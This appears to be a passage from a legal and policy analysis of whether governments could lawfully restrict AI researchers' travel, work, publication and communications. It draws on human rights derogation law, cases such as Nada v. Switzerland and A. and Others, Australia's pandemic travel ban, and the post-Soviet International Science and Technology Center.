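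Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee have proposed a law to limit access to the US government's national laboratories by people from hostile states. They cited more than 5,000 visits by Chinese nationals in a year (*Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026)).

In a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic warned investors that its public positions on AI regulation could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*. Companies list many risks that never happen, and Anthropic does not claim in the filing that officials have taken such action. But the warning shows how a government could punish a company for its opinions by targeting its foreign staff, without restricting any citizens.

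### How long the corrections took

The American controls spread beyond their original targets. A passport policy aimed at communists kept a chemist from a conference on proteins, and a programme against spies led to prosecutions over grant forms. But none of the controls became a general requirement for scientists to get permission to leave the country, and each was eventually ended or narrowed.

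| Control | Who ended or narrowed it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing passports for political beliefs, from 1948 | Supreme Court | 10 years |
| Confining Qian, from 1950 | The government, in talks with China | 5 years |
| Applying the passport ban for party members, from 1962 | Supreme Court | 2 years |
| China Initiative, from 2018 | Justice Department | Just over 3 years |
| Barring foreigners from two Anthropic models, 2026 | Commerce Department | 18 days |

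The record supports some parts of the argument for drift better than others. Officials often used vague categories and evidence that the people affected could not see, and they also extended controls to new groups. The Supreme Court avoided the question of secret evidence in Dayton's case. There is less evidence that gaps in a travel ban lead to controls on communication. The CIA secretly opened letters between the United States and the Soviet Union from the early 1950s until 1973, but it does not seem to have started because passport refusals were failing.

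These cases also make security controls in general look worse than they are, because people remember the ones that went wrong. The limits on foreign work by former American intelligence staff are fairly new but have not so far turned into travel bans. They define the people and the work they cover much more clearly than the 1948 passport policy did. The comparison suggests that a narrow law is less likely to expand, though the evidence would be stronger if the limits had been through a crisis.

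Foreigners had the weakest protection. Kent and Aptheker were citizens, and the court relied on a citizen's freedom to travel. Qian was not a citizen, and the 2026 order applied only to foreigners, who cannot vote. For this reason, a government that wanted to control AI researchers would probably start with foreigners, who make up a large part of the profession.

Winning years later did not restore what people had lost. Dayton waited four years for a ruling on a passport he needed for a particular job. Hu's university dismissed him while he awaited trial and later took him back, but by then he had lost much of his research programme. Qian spent five years under restrictions over secrets that were steadily losing value. A four-year delay would harm an AI researcher even more, because the methods she knew when she applied to leave would be badly out of date by the time she won.

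## Whether an emergency or a treaty would justify more

A government that believed an AI catastrophe was close might argue that the usual rules on exit bans were written for normal times. It could declare an emergency and suspend some rights, or it could agree on controls with other states and say it was only carrying out a treaty. Human rights law lets states suspend some rights under strict conditions, but European judges have been reluctant to accept an international obligation as an excuse.

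### How a state suspends rights

Article 4 of the ICCPR and Article 15 of the European Convention both allow derogation. They are similar because the drafters of the European article worked from an early UN draft, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023).

The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) explains the ICCPR's conditions for suspending rights. A public emergency must threaten the life of the nation, and the government must officially proclaim it. Every measure must be strictly required by the situation, which limits how long it lasts, where it applies and what it covers. The government may not discriminate solely on grounds of race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin, or break its other international obligations. It must immediately tell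 the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which rights it has suspended and why.

The European Convention has similar conditions but does not mention a proclamation. States notify the Secretary General of the Council of Europe.

International lawyers set out more detailed standards at a meeting in Sicily in 1984. The UN Economic and Social Council published them as the *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions in the International Covenant* (1985). The principles do not bind states. They allow a state to derogate only if the danger is actual or imminent and affects the whole population. Economic difficulties alone do not justify derogation, so a government could not derogate only because it feared losing its lead in the AI industry. The legislature should review the measures promptly and at regular intervals, and the state should afterwards compensate people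 it treated unjustly.

### Which rights a state could suspend

A state may suspend most of the rights that controls on AI researchers would restrict, but not all of them.

| Right | Suspension under the ICCPR | Suspension under the European Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the country | Allowed | Allowed (Protocol 4) |
| Publishing | Allowed | Allowed |
| Privacy of correspondence | Allowed | Allowed |
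| Freedom of thought and conscience | Forbidden | Allowed |
| No punishment for acts that were legal at the time | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Governments can derogate from some human rights in an emergency, as Romania did from the Protocol 4 article on freedom of movement during the COVID-19 pandemic. The ban on retroactive punishment, which applies even in an emergency, would matter under the draft AI treaty because an official could change overnight which research is legal. If a method became illegal on Monday, a government could not punish a researcher for using it the previous Friday.

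The ICESCR has no derogation clause, so even in an emergency, a government would normally have to justify restrictions on work and research under the treaty's ordinary rules for limiting rights.

Derogation would also help a government less than it might expect. The UN Human Rights Committee thinks that the restrictions ordinarily allowed on freedom of movement are generally enough in a natural catastrophe or a major industrial accident, and that suspending the right would not be justified. A state would need to derogate only if its restrictions failed the ordinary test, and it would then have to explain why the emergency justifies them.

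An emergency could plausibly allow officials to examine each person less carefully at first. Suppose a laboratory discovered that someone had copied the weights of a dangerous model. A government might be able to stop all 200 people with access from leaving for a week while investigators found out who had done it, but stopping them for a year would be hard to justify.

But however grave the emergency, an exit ban is not strictly required if it would fail to keep know-how in the country, as Russia's bans did.

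### Emergency measures aimed only at foreigners

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain derogated from the right to liberty. A new law allowed the home secretary to detain foreigners whom he suspected of international terrorism but could not deport, usually because they might be tortured at home. Eleven men complained to the European Court of Human Rights in *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom*. Several were held in high-security detention without criminal charge from December 2001 until March 2005. Britain released two others when they chose to leave, one for Morocco and one for France.

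In 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that there was an emergency but ruled that the detentions were disproportionate and discriminatory. The European Court of Human Rights agreed in 2009. The law allowed indefinite detention only of foreigners, although the danger also came from British citizens. An official committee had heard that nearly half of the people under suspicion were British, so the law left much of the danger in place.

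Article 4 of the ICCPR does not list nationality among the forbidden grounds of discrimination, but this reasoning would still apply to an emergency law that stopped only foreign AI researchers from leaving. Such a law would have the same fault as the British one, because the researchers' colleagues who are citizens have the same know-how and may receive the same offers. The government would need evidence that the foreigners were more dangerous. Britain claimed that they were in its own case, but its courts, including one that had seen the secret evidence, were not convinced.

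### Whether a feared AI catastrophe would qualify

Supporters of emergency controls can start from the right to life, which Article 6 of the ICCPR protects and which states cannot suspend even in an emergency. In General Comment No. 36 (2018), the UN Human Rights Committee reads the article as requiring states to act against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private people and companies. If the experts whom Scher and colleagues cite are even roughly right about the risk of extinction, the threat seems foreseeable. A government that waited for proof might get it only after a system had escaped control, when declaring an emergency would be useless.

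*A. and Others* supports them on the timing. Al-Qaeda had not attacked Britain when the government derogated, and the detained men argued that the danger was neither actual nor imminent. The European Court of Human Rights held that a state need not "wait for disaster to strike". It judged the government mainly on what was known at the time, but added that the London bombings of July 2005 had shown that the danger was real.

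The feared disaster would also be large enough to qualify as an emergency. One of the British judges, Lord Hoffmann, thought that even serious terrorist attacks did not threaten the life of the nation, because they did not threaten its institutions or its existence as a civil community. Human extinction would meet even this standard, which the European Court considered too strict.

A government would have difficulty showing that the danger from superintelligence is close and certain enough to justify emergency restrictions. The Siracusa Principles require each emergency measure to address an actual, clear, present or imminent danger, and rule out measures based merely on "an apprehension of potential danger". In 2001 Britain had evidence of planned attacks by an organisation that had just killed thousands of people in the United States. A forecast about superintelligence depends on several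 developments that have not happened yet and that experts disagree about. A government would have a better case if it could cite a particular event, such as tests showing that a new model could help people make a pandemic virus, together with evidence that someone was trying to take the model abroad.

A European government might still persuade the Court that an emergency existed, because the Court gives states a wide margin of appreciation on this question. The judges accepted Britain's assessment that al-Qaeda posed such an emergency, although no other state in the Convention system had derogated over it. Rejections are less common, but they include the emergencies claimed by the military government that seized power in Greece in 1967 and by Armenia during protests after an election.

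The government would then have to show that it needed to restrict researchers in particular. A state has a duty to protect life, but it can choose which measures to use. If it could stop the dangerous work by inspecting data centres or capping training runs, it would meet much of that duty without confining anyone.

### An emergency with no end date

The UN Human Rights Committee says that derogations must be exceptional and temporary, and that a government's main objective must be to restore normal conditions. The European Court has never said that an emergency must be temporary. It accepted one in Northern Ireland that lasted many years, although it looks more critically at emergency measures once the danger declines.

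The danger from AI know-how might never decline in that way. If the emergency is that some people know how to build a dangerous system, it lasts as long as anyone has that knowledge, and emergency powers become ordinary law. Israel shows that this can happen in a democracy. When it ratified the ICCPR in 1991, it declared that it had been in a state of emergency since 1948. It derogated only from the article on liberty, so its notice does not cover the exit ban on Vanunu. But officials restricted him under emergency powers dating from the 1940s.

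Governments can also use emergency powers for something other than the original danger. After terrorist attacks, France passed emergency legislation that officials used to impose home curfews on people suspected of planning violence at a climate summit, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Article 15*. When the Court decides whether a derogation covers a measure, it considers whether the individual case is sufficiently connected to the emergency. Such a curfew might fail that test, and so might an AI emergency order against a researcher who had only criticised the government's AI policy.

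Supporters of emergency controls could reply that the law can set its own end date even if the danger has none, but having to vote again does not make politicians vote differently. Britain's detention law was due to expire after five years, and both Houses of Parliament had to approve it every year. Parliament kept approving it, and a court ruling by the House of Lords led to its replacement.

### Australia's ban on leaving during the pandemic

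Australia is the closest recent example of a democracy that stopped almost everyone from leaving in an emergency. On 18 March 2020 the Governor-General declared a human biosecurity emergency, which gave the health minister power to set emergency requirements (*LibertyWorks Inc v Commonwealth of Australia*, Federal Court of Australia, 2021). Later that month the minister banned citizens and permanent residents from travelling abroad without an exemption, in a country of about 25 million people.

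The Australian government banned foreign travel to prevent travellers from bringing COVID-19 home. In *Court Rejects Challenge To Australian Government Ban On Foreign Travel*, McGuirk reports that people could leave only in "exceptional circumstances" and with a "compelling reason", and describes Australia as the only developed democracy with such a ban.

In 2021 three Federal Court judges dismissed a challenge to Australia's ban on international travel during the COVID-19 pandemic. LibertyWorks, a libertarian group, had argued that the health minister had no power to impose the ban. The judges reasoned that a narrow reading of the Biosecurity Act would limit powers that were meant to be broad, according to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Decisions at a glance*. The court was prepared to accept that the restrictions were "harsh" and intruded on individual rights, but held that the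 Act authorised them, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Federal Court of Australia upholds international travel ban during COVID-19 pandemic*.

The judges interpreted a statute and did not rule that the ban was proportionate under the ICCPR. Australia has no national bill of rights that would have required them to decide this. The government's lawyer defended the order by arguing that it "does not single out" particular people, since the Act restricted the minister's power to impose requirements on identifiable individuals (Karryon's *Still closed international travel ban challenge dismissed in court*). Human rights law starts from the opposite concern, that officials will restrict people without considering their individual circumstances.

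Australia did not notify the UN of a derogation, so under the ICCPR the ban had to meet the ordinary test. Public health is a permitted aim, and fewer departures probably meant fewer infected people returning. The ban was harder to defend as necessary, because Australia already quarantined people when they came back, and that milder measure might have been enough. The government could answer that quarantine places were limited and that every holidaymaker who left would later need one.

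On 1 November 2021 Australia let fully vaccinated citizens and permanent residents leave the country without an exemption, more than 19 months after the ban began. The government repeatedly extended the biosecurity emergency, by up to three months at a time, until it lapsed in April 2022.

Australia banned people from leaving for a year and a half during the pandemic and remained a democracy, so a government that wanted an exit ban for AI researchers could cite it as a precedent. But Australia's ban had a natural end, because officials could count infections, vaccinations and quarantine places, and the reason for it had largely gone once most adults were vaccinated. Millions of voters also wanted it to end, whereas a ban on 5,000 AI researchers would affect too few people to create much political pressure to lift it.

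The reason for confining an AI researcher can last as long as she keeps working, because she learns new methods as old ones lose their value. An AI emergency might end if someone found a reliable way to make advanced systems safe, or if rivals acquired the same know-how and there was nothing left to protect. Officials could not predict when either would happen, and they would be slow to admit that a secret had already got out.

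Australia also feared what travellers would bring back, so a citizen who moved to London permanently posed little danger to people at home. Controls on AI researchers are meant to stop know-how from leaving, so permanent departure is the main danger. Under an exemption system like Australia's, officials could let a researcher attend a funeral abroad, but they would be most likely to refuse her when she wanted to emigrate.

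### Whether an international agreement could override rights

Youssef Nada, an Egyptian and Italian businessman, lived in Campione d'Italia, an Italian town of about 1.6 square kilometres between Switzerland and Lake Lugano. In November 2001 a UN Security Council committee put him on its list of people associated with al-Qaeda. Two months later the Council told states to bar everyone on the list from entering or crossing their territory, and Switzerland complied. From October 2003, when the neighbouring Swiss canton cancelled his border pass, he could hardly leave the town.

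The European Court of Human Rights' *Nada v. Switzerland* (2012) describes Nada's attempts to enter Switzerland and get off the sanctions list. In March 2004 he asked to enter the country for medical treatment and to see his lawyers, and officials refused three days later. In May 2005 the Swiss federal prosecutor closed the investigation of him because the accusations were unsubstantiated. Switzerland kept him on its own list because he was still on the UN's. It also declined to ask the UN to remove him, saying that only the state of his citizenship or residence could make that request. When a rule change let him apply for removal himself, the UN office rejected his application and would not tell him which country had listed him or why.

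The Swiss Federal Court accepted that the sanctions conflicted with his rights, but ruled against him in 2007. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's Charter obligations prevail over those under any other international agreement, and the Swiss judges applied this rule to binding Security Council resolutions. They made an exception only for the most basic norms, such as the bans on torture and slavery. They also worried that sanctions would no longer work uniformly if national courts could disregard them to protect particular people.

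In September 2012 the European Court of Human Rights unanimously ruled for Nada. Monckton Chambers' *Implementation of UN Sanctions must respect human rights* (2012) notes that he had been confined to the enclave for nearly seven years without a specific allegation or a hearing where he could contest one. Northeastern University School of Law's *In Nada v. Switzerland, ECHR Finds Swiss Implementation of UN Counter-Terror Sanctions* (2012) reports that the Court found Switzerland had breached his right to private and family life and his right to an effective remedy. He could not use the right to leave in Protocol 4 because Switzerland has not ratified it.

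The European judges reasoned that Switzerland had some freedom in how it carried out the sanctions and should have used it to take account of the applicant's age, his health and the unusual place where he lived. Because Switzerland could have reconciled its human rights obligations with those under the UN Charter, the judges did not have to decide which came first.

The European Court of Human Rights went further in *Al-Dulimi* (2016), a case about UN sanctions on Iraq. It held that Switzerland should have allowed its courts to review the measures, because nothing in the resolutions explicitly prevented them from doing so. A dissenting opinion called this method of interpretation arguable in *Nada* but unacceptable in *Al-Dulimi*. The dissent has a point, because a court that always finds room for interpretation never has to admit that two obligations conflict. But the method also gives governments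 a reason to provide for court review in the agreements they negotiate.

### What this means for an AI treaty

The draft AI treaty would have a weaker legal position than the sanctions did. An ordinary treaty does not have the priority that Article 103 gives to the UN Charter, and two governments cannot cancel their ICCPR obligations to other states by signing a new agreement with each other. The Security Council could make restrictions on AI research binding on every UN member, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France could veto the resolution.

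Even a Security Council resolution might not protect a European government in court. The draft treaty lets each state choose its penalties and run its own enforcement agency, so a judge could say that the state had been free to respect the researcher's rights and had failed to. The Dutch Supreme Court reasoned similarly about the UN sanctions on Iran. A treaty that explicitly ordered its members to confine named researchers, with no exceptions and no review, would weaken this argument, but getting democratic parliaments to ratify it would be much harder.

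The Swiss judges' concern about uniformity applies strongly to AI, because a research ban works only if nearly everyone obeys it. A court that exempted one expert might undo much of the ban's effect. But letting Nada see a doctor in Switzerland would not have weakened the sanctions on al-Qaeda. If someone examines each request, courts can distinguish one like that from a request to resume banned research.

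Nada's worst problem was that nobody would take responsibility for the decision. Switzerland referred him to the UN, and the UN kept its reasons secret. The draft treaty could leave a researcher in the same position, because an international body would decide which research is prohibited and only states could use the dispute procedure. If her government said it was bound by that body's decision, she would have nowhere to take her complaint.

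A treaty could still help a government justify restrictions under the ordinary test. A state acting alone would need a particularly compelling justification before the European Court of Human Rights, whereas a state acting with forty others could point out that they also judged the danger serious. It could also argue that the controls were more likely to work, since researchers would have fewer places to go. These would be good arguments for a ban on dangerous research but weaker ones for a ban on researchers leaving the country, which would be less necessary if many states had banned the research.

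*Nada* would not help researchers in the United States or China, the two countries that matter most to such a treaty. A researcher in the United States could argue that no treaty can authorise what the Constitution forbids, the principle in the Supreme Court's plurality opinion in *Reid v. Covert* (1957). After *Haig v. Agee*, that argument would protect her publications better than her freedom to travel. A researcher in China would have no European or constitutional court to review what her government had agreed to.

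## Which controls on AI researchers could pass the tests

Suppose a researcher at a frontier laboratory in Munich knows several unpublished methods for training large models and resigns to join a company in a rival state. She has copied no files and has never threatened to reveal anything. The German government wants to keep the methods from the rival for security reasons, but it has less legal freedom to restrict her than most governments would, because Germany is a party to the ICCPR, the ICESCR and Protocol 4.

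The government could choose among eight controls, from a duty of secrecy to a ban on leaving the country. The assessments below are arguments based on the law and the evidence. No court has endorsed them, and a judge might disagree with several.

### Eight controls, from a secrecy duty to an exit ban

Whether a court would uphold a control depends on its wording, so the first table describes each control in a form narrow enough that a court might uphold it. "Listed methods" are types of training method that a published regulation names without revealing how they work.

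| Control | Whom it covers | How long it lasts | Who reviews it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy duty | Everyone who learns the secrets | Until they are public or out of date | Civil courts | Employer |
| Notice of foreign travel | Staff who know listed methods | Employment plus six months | Administrative courts | State |
| Paid non-compete | Staff whose absence is worth a salary | Up to a year | Civil courts | Employer |
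| Permit to work for named foreign employers | People who know listed methods | One year after leaving | Independent tribunal | State |
| Review before publication | Authors of papers on listed methods | 30 days per paper | A judge, within days | State |
| Monitoring of employment and communications | Jobs: people who know listed methods. Messages: named suspects | Jobs: one year. Messages: the term of a warrant | A judge, for each warrant | State |
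| Exit permit | People who know listed methods, for every trip | As long as the methods matter | Tribunal, after a refusal | Mostly the traveller, in delays and lost trips |
| Exit ban | One person, on evidence of a planned leak | A few weeks | A judge, at the start and at each renewal | State, if it was wrong |

The second table applies the necessity and proportionality test to the researcher in Munich.

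| Control | Does it serve the aim? | Would something milder do? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy duty | Yes for facts and files, hardly for skill | No | Passes |
| Notice of foreign travel | A little | Perhaps a security briefing | Passes narrowly |
| Paid non-compete | Yes at home, weakly abroad | Not for tacit knowledge | Passes |
| Permit to work for named foreign employers | Yes, especially for tacit knowledge | Not once she is beyond her employer's reach | Probably passes |
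| Review before publication | Not in her case | Usually the secrecy duty | Fails, except for a short list of methods |
| Monitoring of employment and communications | Partly | For messages, a warrant based on suspicion | Job reports pass, general surveillance fails |
| Exit permit | Hardly | Yes, the foreign-work permit | Fails |
| Exit ban | Only while police secure evidence | Usually | Fails, except briefly against a suspect |

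The order from mild to harsh is only rough. Reading all of a researcher's messages for a year would probably intrude on her life more than keeping her passport for three weeks.

### The close calls

Under a notice rule, the researcher would tell officials that she was flying to Toronto on 3 May and coming back on the 10th. They could warn her about recruiters but could not stop her. If they also demanded her exact route, the rule would come close to the obstacles that General Comment No. 27 criticises, and if she had to wait for a reply, she would in effect need an exit permit. The government would also learn far more from notice of her new job than from notice of her flight. If it already required her to report the job, it would struggle to show why it needed her travel dates too.

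A paid non-compete is easier to justify, but it would probably not stop a researcher from taking a job in Shenzhen. If she started before the non-compete ended, her old employer could stop paying her, but the new company could replace the lost pay.

A permit requirement for foreign work is more likely than a travel ban to be effective and to survive in court. It would restrict the work through which a researcher passes on her skills but not her travel, so most of the reasoning in *Bartik* and *Soltysyak* would not apply.

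The threat of prosecution would mainly deter people who want to come back, even just to visit. A researcher could argue that the right to leave means little if she may not take the job she is leaving for. That argument would be persuasive if she needed a permit to work for any foreign AI company, but much less so if she needed one only for a dozen laboratories with ties to a hostile army.

Her best objection is that the ban protects less as the methods go out of date but restricts her just as much. Epoch AI's estimates of how quickly open models catch up suggest that even a one-year ban is fairly long.

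If the state refuses a researcher the permit, it should pay her for that year. If it refused 20 people a year who each earned €500,000, it would pay €10 million, which a government that took the danger seriously could easily afford. Refusing 2,000 would cost €1 billion, so officials would have to be selective.

Review before publication would not affect this researcher, who wants a job and has no paper to publish, but it could affect her colleagues. Scher and colleagues cite the American Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets government agencies forbid an inventor to disclose or even use an invention described in a patent application. Such an order applies to a specific document that officials have already seen. Reviewing every machine learning paper would delay thousands of harmless ones, and laboratories already keep their most valuable methods secret. Review might pass the tests if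 it covered only a short list of methods, and if officials had 30 days to object and then had to persuade a judge. Even that could fail in the United States, where courts distrust prior restraint.

Monitoring a researcher's employment is much less intrusive than monitoring her messages. German tax offices already know who employs her in Germany, so requiring her to report any foreign job would add little intrusion. But if five of 5,000 researchers were passing on secrets, officials who read everyone's messages would read those of 4,995 innocent people to find them. A warrant against a particular suspect would be less intrusive, but it would miss anyone not already under suspicion.

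An exit ban on the researcher could pass the tests if the laboratory discovered, a week before her flight, that she had uploaded its training code. A judge could then let the police hold her passport for a few weeks while they searched her devices and prosecutors decided whether to charge her. That reason would no longer apply once the search ended.

Controls that would each pass the tests alone could still fail in combination. If a researcher sat out a year's non-compete and then needed a work permit for another year, she would lose two years to protect methods that might be out of date after one. The two periods should run at the same time. Each existing control also weakens the case for adding another, because less risk remains for the new one to remove.

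### Milder means that a state must consider first

A court would ask what the government had tried before it restricted anyone. The government could make laboratories limit who learns each method, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend, or vet people with access to the most sensitive systems, as Khawam and Schnabel propose in Just Security. It could also prosecute theft, as American prosecutors did in Linwei Ding's case.

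A state could sometimes monitor companies instead of people. Scher and colleagues suggest doing this for chip companies, because it would be cheaper than monitoring their engineers and a few rogue engineers would struggle to build a chip factory. Monitoring companies would work less well for training methods, which a small group can improve on modest hardware.

Researchers may also accept some limits voluntarily. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed on guidelines for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, and ruled out some especially dangerous experiments. But voluntary limits work best on people who share the concerns behind them, and a researcher who is leaving for a rival may not share those concerns.

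Governments can also pay people to do something harmless. They tried this on a large scale after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

### The International Science and Technology Center

When the Soviet Union collapsed, its research institutes employed between 30,000 and 75,000 senior weapons scientists, many of whom soon lost much of their pay. Western governments feared that these scientists would sell their skills to Iran, Iraq or North Korea. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, which began funding civilian projects in 1994. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes how the center worked.

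A team of scientists proposed a project, such as a cancer drug or a way to make reactors safer. Their own government had to approve it and certify the scientists' weapons experience. American officials then checked that the work was peaceful and generally wanted at least half the team to be senior weapons scientists. They rejected a rocket for launching several satellites at once, because the same technology could launch several warheads. The Center paid senior scientists $20 to $22 a day, tax-free and straight into their bank accounts, when the average Russian wage was about $4 a day.

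In 2001 the ISTC paid 22,704 people a total of $29.9 million for work equal to 6,020 full-time years, an average of about three months' work and $1,300 each. According to its *Fact Sheets*, by December 2017 it had funded more than 4,200 projects for over $1.2 billion, and some 76,000 scientists had received grants worth $569 million. The Center's figures are not entirely consistent. The later *Fact Sheet* puts total funding at more than $1.6 billion and attributes about $1.5 billion to Russia alone by 2015, when the Center left Moscow for Kazakhstan.

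### Whether the payments worked

*Swords into Market Shares* (Schweitzer, 2000) reports that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets by 2000, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen. Nobody knows how many would have sold secrets without the grants. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that about 300 scientists from the Soviet biological weapons programme had emigrated, but no one knew how many had moved to countries of concern. One former institute director wrote in his memoirs that he had offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992 because he was desperate for work.

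Ball and Gerber's *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005) measured the effect of Western aid by surveying more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty Russian institutes. About a fifth said they would consider working in a "rogue" state. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* reports that 12% of those with Western grants would consider it, compared with 25% of those without. Scientists with Western grants were also less willing to go than those with only Russian grants.

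The gap may partly reflect who received the grants, since a scientist with Western contacts might have been reluctant to move to North Korea anyway. The survey also measured only what people said they would consider. The State Department's ISTC program paid for the survey. Russia's atomic energy ministry kept the interviewers out of its institutes, where many of the nuclear experts worked.

Most of the scientists in the survey approved of controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad. This suggests that many of the people restricted by a narrow foreign-work permit might accept it, though AI researchers in private companies could well answer differently.

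*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2011) provides stronger causal evidence, but about a different programme. In 1993 the financier George Soros offered $500, about a year's salary, to scientists in the former Soviet Union who had published at least three papers in leading journals since 1988. Ganguli compared scientists who just reached the cutoff with similar ones who just missed it. The grants kept people in science and more than doubled their publications, and the published version of the study (Ganguli 2017) found that the effects lasted.

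The $500 grants seem to have reduced emigration only in Moscow. A further $1,000 for the best scientists' teams appears to have made emigration easier, probably because the scientists stayed productive enough to attract offers from abroad. A government that gives AI researchers more chips and staff might likewise make them more attractive to a rival.

The ISTC is a weak precedent for monitoring researchers' employment, although Scher and colleagues cite it as one. In 2000, three-quarters of the senior scientists worked four and a half months or less on American-funded projects, and the agreements did not let auditors check what the scientists did for the rest of the year. Most ISTC scientists still had jobs at institutes that did weapons work, and the National Academies thought some might still be doing weapons research.

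Payments also could not close every route by which know-how left. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe how it increasingly left with foreigners who had trained at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In 1998 Russia closed one such programme for Iranian students in St Petersburg. An exit ban on Russian scientists would not have affected such training either.

Programmes that pay scientists can drift from their purpose, as restrictions can. The Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise* argues that American programmes shifted from creating civilian jobs to the easier task of counting the scientists they had "engaged". They engaged tens of thousands but created a few thousand jobs at most. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined a similar programme at the US Department of Energy and found that more than half of about 6,450 scientists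 had never claimed weapons experience. It also found that 972 were born in 1970 or later, too late to have worked on Soviet weapons. The department had no plan for ending the programme, even though a senior Russian official said it was no longer relevant. Still, an unnecessary grant wastes only money, which is less harmful than an unnecessary exit ban that keeps someone from a dying parent.

### What would keep an AI researcher

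The ISTC could pay five times the average wage because wages in Russia were so low. No government could afford to do the same for frontier AI researchers. The ISTC's grants through 2017 totaled less than $600 million, which would not cover six of the $100 million offers that Aschenbrenner imagined.

A government would therefore have to offer more than pay. Alexander Yen, an Oxford doctoral candidate, argues in *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* (Australian Institute of International Affairs, 2026) that Australia and its allies should keep researchers through better funding and civic purpose instead of copying China's controls. He wants more public money and resources for research, an open culture and few obstacles to movement. He also suggests a shared visa to keep people within the alliance of Australia, Britain and the United States while letting them choose where to live.

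Yen gives the example of Song-Chun Zhu, who left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 for a lavishly funded AI institute in Beijing. In Yen's account, Zhu's ideas had become marginal in the United States and his identity had made people suspicious of him. More funding might have helped with the marginalization, but an exit ban would have made the suspicion worse.

Yen says little about what civic purpose would mean in practice. It could mean a public laboratory with enough chips to study whether frontier systems are safe. That might keep researchers who care about safety, but it would do little to keep those who mainly want to build the most capable model.

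He also acknowledges that there have been no publicly reported high-profile moves from Western to Chinese AI companies. A government that wanted an exit ban would have to explain to a court why it needed such a harsh measure against something that had hardly happened. Supporters of a ban could answer that some moves may be secret and that a single move could be enough to justify it.

Yen's proposal still puts some pressure on researchers. Where the public has paid to train someone, he would allow cooling-off periods, repayment clauses and reports on later jobs. These are mostly among the milder of the eight controls, and the researcher would get something in return. He would also consider "flight risk" when deciding who gets access to leading mentors, computing power and frontier models. He rejects discrimination by nationality, but officials cannot observe a person's future plans, so they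 would probably look at foreign relatives and contacts, which often has much the same effect as discriminating by nationality.

Governments would also spend part of the money competing with their allies for researchers. ITIF's *US Brain Drain Threatens Scientific and Biopharmaceutical Leadership* (2025) describes European schemes that offer American scientists stable funding and secure careers. If an AI researcher moves from San Francisco to Paris, the United States loses her but a hostile state gains nothing.

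Coercion may also be least effective at keeping the researchers with the most valuable know-how. In ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), an analyst named Li suggests that elite researchers may still have the contacts and money to cross borders, while students and mid-career engineers move less.

### If only near-total containment would be enough

Most of these controls can only delay a rival, but a single leak could be fatal if a researcher knew a short method that would let anyone with a few ordinary chips build a system capable of killing everyone. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) considered a smaller version of this problem. It judged the Center a success but warned that the Center could not prevent determined espionage, and that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, who gave atomic secrets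 to the Soviet Union, could do the damage.

Grants and one-year work permits would no longer be enough. The government would need six of the eight controls at once: a secrecy duty, a ban on joining other laboratories at home, a ban on foreign work, review of everything the researcher published, monitoring of her communications and an exit ban. Travel notices and exit permits would be redundant, because she would not travel. The controls would have to last as long as the danger did. Officials would also have to supervise her meetings, because she could still tell a visitor what she knew.

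Even then, the risk of a leak would depend heavily on how many people knew the method. Suppose each of them had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year. With 5,000 people, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 99%, but with 50 people it would be about 5%. To reduce the risk to 1%, the government would have to make each of the 50 people five times less likely to leak, or each of the 5,000 about 500 times less likely. Limiting who learned the method would work far better, and it is also much milder than confinement.

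The harsh controls might pass the necessity and proportionality test for a few dozen people, on the assumption that nothing milder would work and that the harm would be as great as any could be. The government should still pay them in full and have a judge review each case regularly. It should also warn people before they join such a project, as American intelligence agencies must do before some postings.

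But the government would have to prove that assumption. Researchers elsewhere could probably discover such a method, as in Bostrom's thought experiment about easy nuclear bombs. If a rival would find it within a year anyway, confining 50 people for life would keep it from that rival for a year at most.

To prevent independent discovery, governments would have to control everyone in every country who might find the method. That could mean everyone who attends the top AI conferences, or many more people, which is too many for courts to examine individually. A democracy that read their messages and kept them at home indefinitely would also silence many of the people best able to tell the public whether the danger was real.

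A government that expected such a method would do better to ban the research early, as Scher and colleagues propose, than to confine the people who completed it. Researchers could no longer work on that subject, but they could still travel, change jobs and write to their friends. The ban might still fail, because a small secret group with cheap hardware would be very hard to find.
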